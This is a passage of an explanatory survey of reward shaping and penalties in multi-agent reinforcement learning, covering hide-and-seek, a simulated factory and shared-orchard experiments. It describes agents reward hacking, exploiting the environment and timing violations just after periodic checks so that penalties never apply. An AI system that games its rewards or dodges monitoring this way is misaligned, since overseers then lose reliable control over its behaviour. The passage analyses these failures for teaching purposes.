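| Outcome | Task reward only | With the misleading potential | With plain bonuses |
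|---|---|---|---|
| Match | 10 | 5 | 20 |
| Safe route | 9 | 4 | 9 |
| Mismatch | −10 | −15 | 30 |

The potential lowers all three totals by 5, its value in the starting state, so their order stays the same. The bonuses change the order by giving the worst outcome the highest total.

Even with the misleading potential, these agents lost only 1 point out of 10, because the safe equilibrium happened to be almost as good as matching. In a game whose equilibria differ more in payoff, a bad potential could make agents lose much more without violating the theorem.

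Shaping only one agent can also change how the others behave. Devlin and Kudenko cite a 2008 experiment by Babes, Munoz de Cote and Littman on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which a shaped agent led an unshaped one to a joint policy with a higher average reward.

The theorem also applies to equilibria that the designer dislikes. If box surfing is a best response under the hide-and-seek rewards, it remains one whatever potential-based guidance reward is added. Guidance rewards may make agents less likely to discover an exploit, but they can't make the exploit less rewarding once agents find it.

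### Discounting and the end of an episode

The cancellation depends on two details that are easy to get wrong in code. First, the γ in the shaping formula must be the same one the agent learns with.

Suppose a soccer agent stands in front of the goal, in a state with a potential of 10, and can either score for a reward of 1 or stand still. The potential is zero after a goal, and γ = 0.99 in both the shaping term and the agent's discounted return. Scoring earns 1 − 10 = −9. Standing still earns 0.99 × 10 − 10 = −0.1 at every step, for a discounted total of −10 over an endless game. Scoring is better by 1, the same margin as without shaping.

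Suppose the programmer leaves γ out of the shaping formula and uses Φ(s′) − Φ(s). Scoring still earns −9, but standing still now earns 0 at every step, so the agent does better by standing in front of the goal forever. The penalty for standing still in the original formula was needed to balance the potential that the agent gives up when it scores.

The second detail is the potential at the end of an episode. When an episode stops after N steps, shaping adds γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀) to the return. The agent can influence where it finishes, so the γᴺΦ(s_N) term can change which policy is best. Lu and colleagues therefore require the potential to be zero in every terminal state.

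Suppose the matching game ends as soon as the agents match or mismatch, but a mismatch keeps its potential of 15. With no discounting, agents that mismatch get −10 from the task and 15 − 5 = 10 from shaping, for a total of 0, which is still less than the 5 they get for matching. If the designer raised the potential of a mismatch to 30, the total would be 15 and mismatching would become the best outcome, because a leftover potential acts as a bonus for finishing in that state.

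The size of the error depends on the length of the episode. At γ = 0.995, a leftover potential counts for about 61% of its value after 100 steps and almost nothing after 3,000. An error that is negligible in full-length games can therefore matter in training drills that end early.

### Potentials that change during training

A designer may want to revise the potentials while the agents learn, or have a program estimate them from experience. Some researchers believed that an agent couldn't settle on a policy until its shaping rewards had settled. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved otherwise. The equilibria stay the same if the formula uses each state's potential at the time the agent entered it:

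F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

If a state has a potential of 2 when the agent arrives and the designer raises it to 5 before the agent leaves, the shaping reward on leaving must still subtract 2 so that the potentials cancel as before. A program that looks up the current value would subtract 5 and leave an error of −3 in the agent's return.

The researchers tested the result in a maze whose shortest route took 41 steps. Each time the agent entered a state, that state received a new random potential between 0 and 50, so the potentials never settled. The agent learned more slowly than an agent without shaping, but it still found the 41-step route.

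They also returned to the matching game, this time with a reward of 5 for the safe route. Unshaped agents matched less than 10% of the time by the end of training. Agents with random potentials matched more often, even when a mismatch always had a much higher potential than anything else, and they never settled on mismatching. The random rewards gave no useful guidance, but they changed how the agents explored.

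The unshaped agents did far worse here than the 72% in the earlier experiment, even though the safe route was less attractive. They had only 500 episodes instead of 100,000, and their rate of random exploration fell by 1% after every episode. Under those conditions, almost anything that made them try more combinations could have helped, so this result doesn't show that random shaping is generally a good idea.

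Changing potentials do lose the equivalence with initial Q-values, since no starting estimate can include information that arrives later.

### When learners don't reach an equilibrium

The theorem describes a game's equilibria but doesn't establish whether agents will reach one. Independent learners don't always converge to an equilibrium, although Devlin and Kudenko write that they will, given enough time. The known obstacles Garrido-Merchán lists include impossibility results for "uncoupled" learning, in which each agent adjusts its policy without using the others' rewards. No such learning rule is certain to reach a Nash equilibrium in every game.

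Learners that use neural networks depart further from the theorem's assumptions. A table of Q-values can hold a separate estimate for every state, but a network has to generalise across states, so a large shaping reward in one situation can alter its behaviour in others. Training also ends after a limited number of steps, when the shaping reward may still influence the agents' behaviour more than the task reward does.

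This happened in a football experiment with potential-based shaping. In *Vision-Based Generic Potential Function for Policy Alignment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) multiplied their shaping reward by a weight of 0.1, 0.5 or 1. A multiple of a potential is still a potential, so all three versions have the same equilibria. The agents nevertheless won most often at 0.5. Their win rate was low at 1, which the researchers attribute to the frequent shaping rewards outweighing the rare reward for a goal.

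### Fading the guidance out

Another approach is to use whatever guidance rewards seem helpful and reduce them to zero during training. The guidance doesn't need any special form, because by the end the agents are learning from the task reward alone. In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2018) first gave simulated wrestlers and other competitors frequent rewards for basic movement. They then steadily reduced the weight on these rewards to zero, leaving only the reward for winning.

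In the matching game, the plain bonuses stayed in place, and the agents learned to mismatch and kept doing so. Suppose the designer had instead multiplied the bonuses by a weight w that fell from 1 to 0. A mismatch would earn 40w − 10 and a match 10w + 10, so matching would become the better outcome once w fell below two thirds. Either agent could then gain by switching its action, and the pair would have a good chance of learning to match if they were still exploring.

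Fading works less well when the guidance has led agents into a bad equilibrium of the original game. In the earlier stag hunt, the extra 1.5 for hares moved both hunters from stag to hare. If the designer removes the bonus, each hunter still gets 3 for a hare and would get only 1 for hunting the stag alone, so neither has a reason to switch back.

A fixed schedule also requires the designer to guess when the agents have learned enough. In *Emergent Coordination Through Competition*, Liu, Lever and colleagues (2019) instead used match results to adjust the shaping rewards during training. They trained a population of 32 agents on simulated two-against-two soccer, each with its own weights for several simple shaping rewards. When an agent's expected win rate against another fell below 47%, it could be replaced by a copy of a stronger one with slightly altered settings. Weights that helped agents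 win therefore spread through the population.

Liu and colleagues chose shaping rewards that did not themselves encourage teamwork and could produce degenerate behaviour if badly scaled. Over training, the weights shifted from these frequent individual rewards towards the reward for the match. The agents moved at random at first, then chased the ball, and later showed some cooperation.

Each reward also had its own discount factor, so an agent could value a distant goal highly while giving weight to shaping rewards only in the near future. In the opening example, discounting touches at 0.9 instead of 0.99 would cut the value of endless touching from 5.0 to about 0.53, less than the 0.82 for the goal. A robot could still gain by touching the ball a few times before shooting. Unlike potentials, these rewards are not guaranteed to leave the equilibria unchanged. The protection comes from selecting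 agents that win, which works only if the designer wants agents that win matches.

### Potentials from pictures

Writing a good potential by hand takes knowledge of the task. "A football team should keep its formation" is easy to say but much harder to turn into a formula over the positions of 22 players. Ma and colleagues instead used a model that matches pictures with text. At each step, their program draws the pitch from above, with the players as coloured circles and lines marking the formations. The potential is the similarity between this picture and an instruction such as "The blue team is performing a coordinated attack."

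A second model, which can interpret video, analyzes a replay every 50 rounds of training and chooses the next instruction from a list of seven. One instruction might encourage passing and the next a better formation. The method uses the agents' own discount factor and sets the potential to zero at the end of each episode, so it keeps the full guarantee.

The guarantee is useful here because the picture model may score a position inaccurately. A team that merely arranges itself to look like a coordinated attack gains potential but loses it when the arrangement breaks up or the episode ends, so the appearance has no lasting value at equilibrium.

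Ma and colleagues trained all 11 players on a team, rewarding only goals, against opponents that followed a fixed program. On the harder setting, teams trained with standard methods stopped improving after about 15 million steps. One player dribbled towards the goal while the others wandered to the sideline or gathered in a corner. The team with picture-based shaping eventually won more often and passed the ball in recognisable combinations. It also did better than a team whose potential was based on how dangerous each part of the pitch had been at the 2018 World Cup. On the easier setting, the team with picture-based shaping took longer to learn than most of the other teams but again finished with a higher win rate.

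When the researchers kept a single instruction throughout training, the team's style matched it. For example, an instruction to attack led to more shots. This fits the earlier results on equilibrium selection, since the guidance strongly affected which policies the agents learned without changing the task's equilibria.

### Learning the whole reward function

*ARMS* (Abboud and Gal, 2026) generates shaping rewards without instructions or a hand-written potential. It trains a neural network to produce a reward at every step, and this reward replaces the task reward. Training alternates between letting the agents learn from the network's rewards and updating the network. Each update compares pairs of short recordings of the agents' behaviour and adjusts the network to rank higher the recording that earned more task reward.

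Abboud and Gal prove that the equilibria stay the same if, for every agent and any fixed policies of the others, the new reward ranks all possible courses of events in the same order as the task reward. The proof also requires that nothing happen by chance.

When outcomes depend on chance, the network's reward can rank them in the same order as the task reward and still change which action is best. Suppose three outcomes have task rewards of 0, 4 and 10, and the network gives them 0, 6 and 10. An agent must choose between the middle outcome for certain and an even chance of the other two, which averages 5 under both rewards. It should gamble under the task reward, where the middle outcome is worth 4, but not under the network's reward, where it is worth 6. The same problem arises when other agents choose their actions at random, as learning agents usually do while they explore.

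In practice, training only approximates the correct ranking. The recordings were also 16 steps long, while the task reward arrived every 20 or 30 steps in many of the tests, so some recordings contained no reward to compare. The theorem is a reason to expect the method to work, but it doesn't cover the agents that Abboud and Gal trained.

The experiments with ARMS used groups of 8, 16 and 32 agents navigating a grid with obstacles. Agents received a new destination each time they reached one. They earned 0.01 for each step onto a marked point along their planned route, but received these rewards in a lump every 20 steps. With 16 agents and one of the two learning algorithms, the total reward by the end of training was about 2,156 with ARMS, compared with 1,307 with a distance-based potential and 1,213 without shaping. When agents received their rewards immediately, ARMS had no advantage.

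Despite the higher totals, the trained agents hardly ever reached their destinations. At the exploration setting used in these tests, the group of 16 completed about 0.002 journeys per step, or about one journey every two 256-step episodes. Many agents had learned to step back and forth, collecting the reward for a marked point on every other step, much like the robot vibrating beside the ball.

Stepping back and forth earns at most half as much as walking steadily along the route, so it was not the best policy even under the original reward. Abboud and Gal attribute the behavior to a feedback loop. Agents that block one another early in training produce repetitive recordings, the reward network learns only from those recordings, and its rewards then encourage the same repetitive behavior.

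More exploration helped break the loop. The group of 16 then completed about 0.031 journeys per step, or eight per episode, though results varied widely between runs. With 32 agents, journeys per step rose from 0.010 to 0.118. On 50 new maps, the groups trained with more exploration also collided less than those with a distance potential or no shaping. However, Abboud and Gal give journey counts only for ARMS, so their results don't show that it led to more completed journeys than the alternatives.

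## Adding a penalty and predicting what agents will do instead

A penalty can make an exploit less attractive because the agent never recovers the reward it loses. Correctly implemented potential-based shaping can't do this, since it adds the same amount to every policy's return. To set a penalty, a designer has to estimate how much reward the agent gains from the unwanted behaviour, then work out which behaviour will earn the highest return once the penalty applies.

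### When a penalty outweighs the gain

Let g be how much more an agent earns from a behaviour than from its best alternative. The designer charges a penalty p, but the program detects the behaviour only with probability q, and the charge arrives k steps after the act. Valued at the moment the agent acts, its expected loss is γᵏ × q × p. The penalty therefore deters the behaviour only if

γᵏ × q × p > g

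Suppose an exploit gains an agent 4 units of reward, the penalty is 10, and the discount factor γ is 0.95. If the penalty is certain and immediate, the agent does better to stop. If the program catches only half the cases, the expected loss is 5, which still outweighs the gain. If the penalty also arrives 20 steps late, the discounted expected loss drops to about 1.8, and the agent does better to continue. The designer would then need a penalty above about 22 to deter it.

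Increasing the penalty p doesn't always make up for a low detection probability q, because agents can influence q. Suppose a program checks positions every tenth step. If an agent leaves the play area for one step at a random time, the program catches it about a tenth of the time. But an agent that can track the time step may learn to leave just after a check, which reduces q to zero, so a penalty of any size has no effect.

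Delaying a penalty also makes learning harder. If the penalty arrives 20 steps late, the agent has taken 20 other actions that could have caused it. Applying the penalty immediately avoids this problem, but some harms only become visible at the end of an episode.

The designer also has to decide which agents to penalize. If a team of four splits a penalty p equally and the offender keeps the whole gain g, the offender loses only p/4, so p has to be more than 4g to deter it. Applying the full penalty to each teammate restores the deterrent and gives the others a reason to stop the offender, but it also punishes agents for something they didn't do, which makes credit assignment harder.

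Averaging rewards across a team can stop a penalty from working. Suppose one agent's act gives each of the team's four agents, including itself, a reward of 2, and only the offender receives a penalty of 3. The offender loses 1 overall, so it stops. If the team averages all its rewards, as OpenAI Five did at full team spirit, each agent gains 2 and loses 0.75. The act then has a net reward of 1.25 for every agent, including the offender, so the penalty no longer deters it.

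Even a penalty that satisfies the condition may not lead agents to the intended behaviour. Suppose one exploit earns 10, another earns 8, the intended task earns 6 and doing nothing earns 0. A penalty of 3 on the first exploit reduces its reward to 7, so the agent switches to the second. The agent will choose the task only if penalties reduce the first exploit's reward by more than 4 and the second's by more than 2. If clumsy attempts at the task also trigger penalties totalling more than 6, the agent earns more by doing nothing than by attempting it.

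### The boundary in hide-and-seek

The boundary penalty in hide-and-seek, 10 points for being outside an 18-metre square, is a good test of the condition because the possible gain is easy to calculate. Each round lasts 240 steps, and the first 40% are an unscored preparation phase, which leaves 144 steps with rewards. At each of these, a hider gets 1 if its team stays hidden and −1 if not, so hiding is worth 2 points a step, or up to 288 over the round before discounting.

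If this penalty applied only once, it would not deter a hider that could stay out of sight by leaving, because the hider would recover the 10 within five steps. If it applies at every step outside, a concealed hider gets 1 − 10 = −9 per step there, compared with −1 for staying inside in full view, so a long stay outside is never worthwhile. A very short trip still could be, for example if one step outside kept the team hidden for six steps when it would otherwise have been seen.

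*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* states that agents receive −10 "if they go too far outside", which could mean a penalty at every step outside the boundary or a single penalty for crossing it. A penalty at every step seems more likely, since the game also computes its visibility reward at every step. A hider could also avoid a single penalty by crossing the boundary during the unscored preparation phase, if that phase is also free of penalties.

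The gain from leaving also depends on what the other agents have learned. When hiders can only run and seekers usually catch them, finding a safe place outside raises the hiders' reward by nearly 2 per step. Once hiders can build a shelter that seekers can't enter, leaving gains them almost nothing. Leaving becomes attractive again when the seekers find a way in. A designer who tested a small penalty while the shelters were working might wrongly conclude that it was large enough.

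OpenAI introduced the penalty to keep agents within a reasonable space. Packt Hub, a technology news site, reported that without it, hiders in rare cases learned to take a box and run with it endlessly. The box probably helped by blocking the seekers' view. The behaviour may have been rare because a good shelter earns hiders the same reward as running away, so hiders that had learned to build one had little reason to run.

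When Baker and colleagues trained one hider against one seeker in an area without walls, the hider also ran away behind boxes, using them as movable shields, and only two of the six stages of strategy emerged. When they added randomly placed walls and changed nothing else, including the rewards, all six stages emerged. Walls make a shelter easier to complete because a hider can build against them.

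In another version, with a single fixed room, the designers also penalised agents for taking objects out of the area. A boundary penalty that covers only agents leaves them free to remove an object their opponents need.

### The trap in the food-protection game

Baker and colleagues also tried a game in which the teams compete over food. Three hiders and two seekers play in a walled area with seven long boxes. The program scatters 50 food pellets over a large square in the centre. Whenever a seeker collects a pellet, each seeker gets a reward of 3, each hider loses 3, and the pellet disappears for good.

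A round lasts 200 steps. Only the hiders can move for the first 100 steps, both teams can move for the next 40, and only the seekers can move for the last 60. After the preparation phase, a hider that gets too close to a wall receives a penalty of 1, which the designers added to keep hiders near the food.

Baker and colleagues expected the hiders to build a large fort around as much of the food as possible. After about 70 billion samples of experience, the hiders had instead learned to imprison the seekers, a behaviour the researchers call "completely surprising". Seekers can't move by themselves during preparation, but hiders can push them. Two hiders pushed the seekers into a corner while the third followed at a distance. The third then quickly fetched a box to start closing the trap, leaving the other two hiders room to get out. The hiders learned to use two boxes so that the seekers couldn't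 escape.

Hiders get the same reward for protecting the food as for immobilising the seekers. Their maximum score in this game is zero, which they reach if the seekers collect nothing, whether the walls enclose the food or the seekers. The trap also takes much less building than a fort in the middle of the room, because the corner already provides two of the four sides.

A related experiment suggests that the expected fort was too difficult to learn. Three hiders with eight long boxes played hide-and-seek and also earned rewards for eating. Each time they ate, new food appeared somewhere in a central square, so a useful fort had to surround the whole square. The hiders learned to build such a fort after 15 billion samples when the square was a sixth as wide as the play area, and after 45 billion when it was a fifth as wide. When it was a quarter as wide, they ignored the food and built a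 small fort for themselves. The food-protection game spread its food over a square at least two thirds as wide as the play area and gave the hiders one fewer box.

The researchers then varied the boundary penalty. The hiders built the trap each time.

| Boundary penalty | Samples needed | How the hiders adapted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35 billion | One hider stayed in the trap with the seekers |
| After preparation only | 70 billion | All the hiders got out of the trap |
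| Throughout the round | 140 billion | Hiders stayed near the centre and pushed the seekers with a long box |

Each change in behaviour reduces the hiders' penalty. Without the penalty, a hider loses nothing by staying in the corner. If the penalty applies at every step after preparation, a hider in the corner would lose up to 100, so it has an incentive to leave before scoring starts. If the penalty also covers the preparation phase, hiders can push the seekers with a box while staying away from the wall.

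None of these versions removes the incentive to build the trap. Without any defence, each hider could lose 150, the value of all 50 pellets. Even if each hider spent 20 steps near a wall and lost 1 for each step, the trap would still be well worth building. The longer the penalty applied, the more experience the hiders needed to find the strategy. Baker and colleagues give only one figure for each version, so the exact doubling could be a coincidence.

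The penalty depended on where the hiders stood, but the trap worked because the hiders could push seekers that couldn't resist. A designer could prevent the trap by fixing the seekers to the floor during preparation. The hiders might then build a small fort around the seekers wherever they were, which would take more boxes but earn the same reward. Bringing the seekers in only after the preparation phase would prevent both strategies.

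### Penalties in a simulated factory

In hide-and-seek, the designers used a penalty to keep agents within one area. Factory robots have to follow many rules while getting their work done. Ritz, Phan and colleagues (*SAT-MARL*, 2020) tested penalties as a way to get up to eight agents to do both in a simulated factory.

The factory is a five-by-five grid of machines. Each agent carries an item that needs four processing tasks, arranged in two pairs. An agent can do the tasks within a pair in either order but has to finish the first pair before starting the second. At each step, it can move in one of four directions, join the queue for a machine or stay still. Most cells have room for only one agent, so agents often get in each other's way. An episode lasts at most 50 steps.

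The agents were supposed to use only the machines they needed, keep to the marked paths and avoid collisions. In one experiment, they also had to freeze whenever an emergency signal was on. The researchers compared seven reward schemes, all of which subtracted 0.1 per step.

| Scheme | Reward for progress | Additional penalties |
|---|---|---|
| r0 | 5 for a finished item | None |
| r1 | 1 for each finished task | None |
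| r2 | 1 for each finished task | 0.2 for machine use |
| r3 | 1 for each finished task | 0.1 for leaving the path |
| r4 | 1 for each finished task | 0.4 for a collision |
| r5 | 1 for each finished task | All of the above, plus 1 for moving during an emergency |
| rx | 1 for each finished task | Same as r3 at first, with the others added during training |

Collisions and wrong turns bring the agents no benefit. An agent that tries to enter a full cell stays where it is and wastes a step, which lowers its reward by 0.1 even under r1. In the deterrence condition, g is already negative. Yet agents trained with r1 were still breaking these rules at the end of training. The extra penalties therefore worked mostly as guidance, strengthening the signal about mistakes that agents already had a reason to avoid.

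The emergency rule is different because agents can finish sooner by ignoring the signal. Moving during an emergency saves an agent roughly one step, worth 0.1, unless the agent needs that step to finish a task before time runs out. The penalty of 1 is immediate and certain, so it should easily deter an ordinary violation.

With four agents, small penalties reduced wrong machine use and path violations, but reducing collisions took larger ones. The path penalty had no effect on speed, while the machine penalty made agents take more steps to finish, especially when it was large. The combined scheme, r5, clearly reduced violations without making the agents slower overall. With r0, which rewards only finished items, the agents didn't learn to do the job.

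The drawbacks became clearer with eight agents. Ritz and colleagues used three learning algorithms. One trained each agent separately on its own rewards, and the other two, VDN and QMIX, trained the agents on a shared reward. With all three, r5 reduced violations but increased the number of steps it took for every agent to finish. The researchers suppose that the agents were competing for machines and paths in the crowded factory. A penalty can make an agent wait for another to pass, but the agents still need to learn which one should go first.

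Under rx, the researchers introduced the missing penalties after 2,000 and 3,000 of the 5,000 training episodes. The separately trained agents benefited most, breaking almost as few rules as with r5 and finishing nearly as quickly as with r1. VDN was only slightly faster than with r5, and QMIX's results fell between those for r1 and r5.

Increased exploration may also explain the success of rx. Each time the researchers changed the penalties, they also raised the agents' rate of random exploration back to 25%, which could have helped the agents find better routes even without the gradual introduction of penalties. Training agents with r5 and the same increases in exploration would separate the two effects.

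### Why the factory rewards aren't protected by the theorem

Inspired by potential-based shaping, Ritz and colleagues put everything they wanted from the agents, including finished tasks, into a potential and rewarded the agents only for changes in it. By the theorem in the previous section, shaping doesn't change the equilibria of the game defined by the task reward. But the factory has no separate task reward, so that guarantee doesn't help here.

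In most of the experiments, the shaping formula used γ = 1 while the agents learned with γ = 0.95, and the potential wasn't reset at the end of an episode. Under those conditions, the shaping terms act as ordinary rewards and penalties: an agent gains 1 for finishing a task and loses 0.4 for a collision. The results are useful evidence about how such rewards work, but they don't come with a theoretical guarantee. The researchers acknowledge the mismatch in γ but judge its practical effect negligible, partly because learners with deep neural networks have no proof of optimality anyway.

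In the emergency experiment, they tried to satisfy the theorem by also using γ = 1 for the learners and moving agents to a state with zero potential at the end. This creates a worse problem, because an agent can earn the same total by finishing its tasks or by standing still. An agent that starts with zero potential and finishes all four tasks in 30 steps without a violation earns 4 for the tasks and loses 3 for the steps, so its potential is 1. Moving to the final state takes that 1 away, leaving a total of 0. An agent that stands still for 50 steps reaches a potential of −5, gets the 5 back at the end, and also has a total of 0.

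An agent that ignores the emergency signal also loses 1 for each violation and regains those points in the final step. Under the rewards as described, every policy has the same return, so the agents have no incentive to finish their work or obey the rules.

Yet the trained agents learned to follow the rules, and with rx they also completed their tasks, possibly because their networks learned to predict the frequent rewards during the episode but not the large correction at the end. If so, the agents succeeded because they failed to learn part of the reward function, and agents that learned it more accurately might have done worse.

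A safer design would keep the reward for finished items as the task reward and use a potential only to guide agents towards the right machines. Penalties for real violations should stay outside the potential, because otherwise it would cancel them out at the end of the episode.

### When doing nothing pays best

Large penalties can discourage agents from attempting the task at all. If we treat the r5 rewards as ordinary rewards, a skilled agent in the factory earns 4 for its tasks and loses little to penalties. A beginner might finish one task and collide three times, for a total of 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 before the per-step penalty. The beginner would do better by waiting at the entrance, where it receives the same per-step penalty but never collides, because there is room for everyone.

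Waiting is still far worse than skilled work, but an agent that stops moving also stops gathering the experience it needs to become skilled. Random exploration makes it move occasionally, but at first these movements mostly cause more collisions. Introducing penalties later avoids the problem by letting agents learn the task first.

In the emergency experiment, six agents trained with r5 from the start learned to obey the signal and made few other violations, but they failed to finish within the 50 steps. With rx, the agents obeyed the rules and finished in reasonable time. We would expect this if the early penalties had made the r5 agents too cautious. But Ritz and colleagues don't describe how the r5 agents spent their time, and these agents may have taken long detours instead of standing still.

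Other agents can make this kind of caution temporary or permanent. If most agents in the factory stay at the entrance, the paths are empty, so the first agent to leave will have few collisions and can learn quickly. Penalties for failed cooperation make caution last, because the more often one agent avoids the joint task, the riskier it becomes for the other to try, as in Tang and colleagues' harsher stag hunt. Those hunters could hunt hares instead, but agents with no other way to earn a reward might learn to do nothing.

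Some designers penalise inaction directly. In *Train Multiple Agents for Area Coverage*, an example from the software company MathWorks' documentation, robots explore a grid together. A robot gets a reward of 2 for entering an unexplored cell and loses 0.5 for entering one that it or another robot has already explored. It loses 1 for colliding or trying to leave the grid, and it receives a "lazy penalty" of 1 for an action that results in no movement.

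Without the lazy penalty, a robot surrounded by explored cells could wait without losing any reward. If the nearest unexplored cell were five moves away, the robot would lose 2 crossing four explored cells and gain 2 on reaching the new one, so that cell alone would not make the trip worthwhile. With the penalty, the robot loses 1 for each step it waits but only 0.5 for each move into an explored cell. It can still avoid the penalty by stepping back and forth between two explored cells, so the designer has to rely on the reward for new cells to make the movement useful.

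A designer can also program the system to block forbidden actions, so that no penalty is needed. This works well when an action is always wrong. Ritz and colleagues point out that it may not help when several agents need to use the same exit. The program can stop them from colliding, but they may all remain stuck in front of the exit if they don't learn to take turns.

### Letting the penalty adjust during training

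With a fixed penalty, the designer has to guess how much the agents gain from a violation. In constrained learning, the designer instead sets a limit, such as no more than four violations per episode, and the program adjusts the penalty during training. A common method charges a weight λ for each violation and updates it after every episode:

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (violations − limit))

Here η controls how quickly the penalty weight λ changes. λ rises when violations exceed the limit and falls when they are below it. The agents maximise their task reward minus λ for each violation. If detection is certain and immediate, a violation remains worthwhile until λ rises above g.

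A penalty that adjusts to the gain from a violation can be useful with several learning agents because that gain changes as they learn. If hiders suddenly had more to gain from leaving the play area, for example, the penalty would rise too. A fixed penalty has to be large enough for the most tempting situation, which may make it unnecessarily harsh for agents early in training.

Constrained learning can also undo some of the damage from a penalty that has become too large. If agents stop working because λ is too high, violations fall below the limit, and λ falls until working is worthwhile again. But with a limit of zero, λ can rise but never fall, because violations can't go below zero. If every agent makes an occasional mistake while learning, the penalty may keep growing until they all stop working.

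Even with a sensible limit, the agents may never settle on a policy that meets it. Suppose they have ten opportunities for a violation in each episode and gain 0.3 from each. With a fixed penalty of 0.2, they take all ten, and with a penalty of 0.4, they take none. Now let the limit be four violations and the step size η be 0.01. The penalty λ rises by 0.06 after an episode with ten violations and falls by 0.04 after one with none. If the agents respond immediately, λ will oscillate around 0.3, and they will commit ten violations in about two episodes out of five. The average is four, but every episode has either ten violations or none. A designer who stops training at an arbitrary moment may end up with agents that break the rule at every opportunity.

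This is an extreme case because every violation is worth the same. If some are worth more than others, λ can settle at a level that prevents only the less valuable ones. A shared limit then affects how violations are divided among the agents. For example, agent A might gain 0.5 from each violation and agent B 0.2, with four opportunities each. Under a joint limit of four, λ can settle between 0.2 and 0.5, so A commits four violations and B none, for a total gain of 2. If each agent instead has its own limit of two and averages two violations, the total gain is 1.4. The joint limit brings a higher reward but lets one agent use the whole allowance. That may be fine for energy use but not for collisions, if the same robot always causes them.

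Detecting violations matters as much as it does with a fixed penalty. The program adjusts the penalty weight λ according to the violations it counts, so agents that learn to avoid detection will appear to meet the limit, and the penalty may even fall.

The gradual scheme in the factory works similarly to constrained learning, except that the researchers decided in advance when to increase the penalties. They suggest using a schedule that responds to the agents' progress instead. The designer would still have to choose the limits, which can take some experimentation. *Safe Multi-Agent*, Safety-Gymnasium's documentation for a set of test environments, includes tasks in which several agents jointly control one simulated robot and must keep its speed under a limit. A robot can be divided among agents in many ways, and the developers ran experiments to set suitable limits for only eight typical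 combinations.

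## Fines, taxes and punishment between agents

In hide-and-seek and the factory, the program applied every penalty according to the designer's rules. In a mixed-motive game, the designer can also let agents penalise one another, or let a separate learner set fines or taxes. An agent can then use penalties against its rivals, and agents that are fined or taxed can change their behaviour to lose less reward.

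### Removing rivals from a shared orchard

In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) studied twelve agents that share a field of apples. An agent gets a reward of 1 for each apple it collects. The probability that a new apple appears in an empty spot is 0.1 per step if more than four apples remain nearby, 0.01 if one or two remain, and 0 if none do. A patch that the agents strip stays bare until the 1,000-step episode ends. All the agents would do better if they left some apples so that more could grow, but an agent that holds back mostly leaves more for the others.

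Each agent can also fire a beam that removes any agent it hits from the game for 25 steps. A hit gives neither agent a direct reward or penalty, but the agent that was hit can't harvest while it is out, and the one that fired loses the time it spent aiming.

Training went through three phases. For about 900 episodes, apples stayed plentiful while the agents learned to find them. The agents soon stopped firing the beam because it brought no benefit. Then they became so good at harvesting that they stripped the field about halfway through each episode. At the low point, they collected less than half as many apples as they had when moving at random. After about 1,500 episodes, the agents discovered that when apples are scarce, using the beam to remove a rival leaves more for the agent that fires. They gradually learned to do this even when apples were more plentiful, and the harvest recovered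 to slightly above its original level.

No agent received a reward for conserving apples. The field recovered because fewer agents were harvesting at any one time. When the researchers disabled the beam, the agents learned to harvest much less sustainably, which supports this explanation. Each hit removes an agent for 25 of the episode's 1,000 steps, so keeping four of the twelve agents out for a whole episode would take about 160 hits.

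The agents fired the beam more than was good for the group. Perolat and colleagues compared policies from late in training that used the beam with policies that didn't. An agent always did better using it, so the only equilibrium was for everyone to fire, but the group's total reward was highest when seven agents didn't fire.

Agents could also use the beam to keep others out of an area. When only one of the twelve agents could fire, it took over a small territory, harvested it sustainably and earned more than the others, who depleted most of the remaining field. In another experiment, all the agents could fire and walls divided the field into regions. Rewards were more unequal when each region had a single entrance, because one agent could guard it. The first agent to learn to do this took most of the reward for a long time. The others eventually caught up if the regions were equally productive,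 but not if apples were denser in one region.

The total harvest doesn't show these differences, so Perolat and colleagues also measured equality, how late in the episode agents collected their rewards, and how much time agents spent out of the game.

### Rewards for not falling behind

Agents in the orchard fired because it helped them collect apples. A designer can also give agents a reason to punish by making their reward depend on how much the others earn. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, adapted a formula that economists use to model people who dislike unequal outcomes. With N agents, agent i receives

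uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

Here r is an agent's original reward, and the sums run over all the other agents j. The weight α sets the penalty for earning less than others, which the researchers compare to envy. The weight β sets the penalty for earning more, which they compare to guilt.

In the prisoner's dilemma from earlier, an agent that defects against a cooperator gets 5 while the other gets 0. Guilt lowers the defector's reward to 5 − 5β. If β is above 0.4, this is less than the 3 it would get by cooperating, so mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium too, whereas summed payoffs made cooperation the better choice whatever the other agent did. Envy makes cooperating with a defector even less attractive, so it can't help in this game unless the agents also have a way to punish.

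Envy can make punishment rewarding in itself. Suppose two agents have rewards of 10 and 2, with α = 5. The poorer agent's shaped reward is 2 − 5 × 8 = −38. If it gives up 1 to fine the richer agent 4, their rewards become 6 and 1, and the poorer agent's shaped reward rises to 1 − 5 × 5 = −24. This is a gain of 14, even if the richer agent never changes its behaviour.

With these weights, the poorer agent's shaped reward rises by 5 for each point the richer agent loses and falls by 6 for each point the poorer agent spends, because spending also puts it further behind. The poorer agent therefore benefits from imposing any fine of more than 1.2 times what it spends, as long as it is still behind afterwards. The formula doesn't take into account how the richer agent got ahead. It may have overharvested or broken a rule, but it may also have been more skilful or started in a better place.

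Hughes and colleagues observed this in a game where two agents are in separate rooms and one agent has twice as many apples as the other. The agent with fewer apples can press a button that removes all the other's remaining apples. Ordinary agents didn't press it, since they gained nothing by doing so, but envious agents did.

*Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) tested CNM, an existing method that gives agents extra rewards for punishing in line with a group norm. Two agents were supposed to collect coins of their own colour and leave the other's alone. They learned to punish every action and collected the extra rewards without ever learning to pick up coins, which is reward hacking by the definition used earlier.

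### Cleanup and Harvest

Hughes and colleagues also tested inequity aversion in two larger games, each with five agents. An agent in either game can fine another, which lowers its own reward by 1 and the other agent's by 50. They found the strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05.

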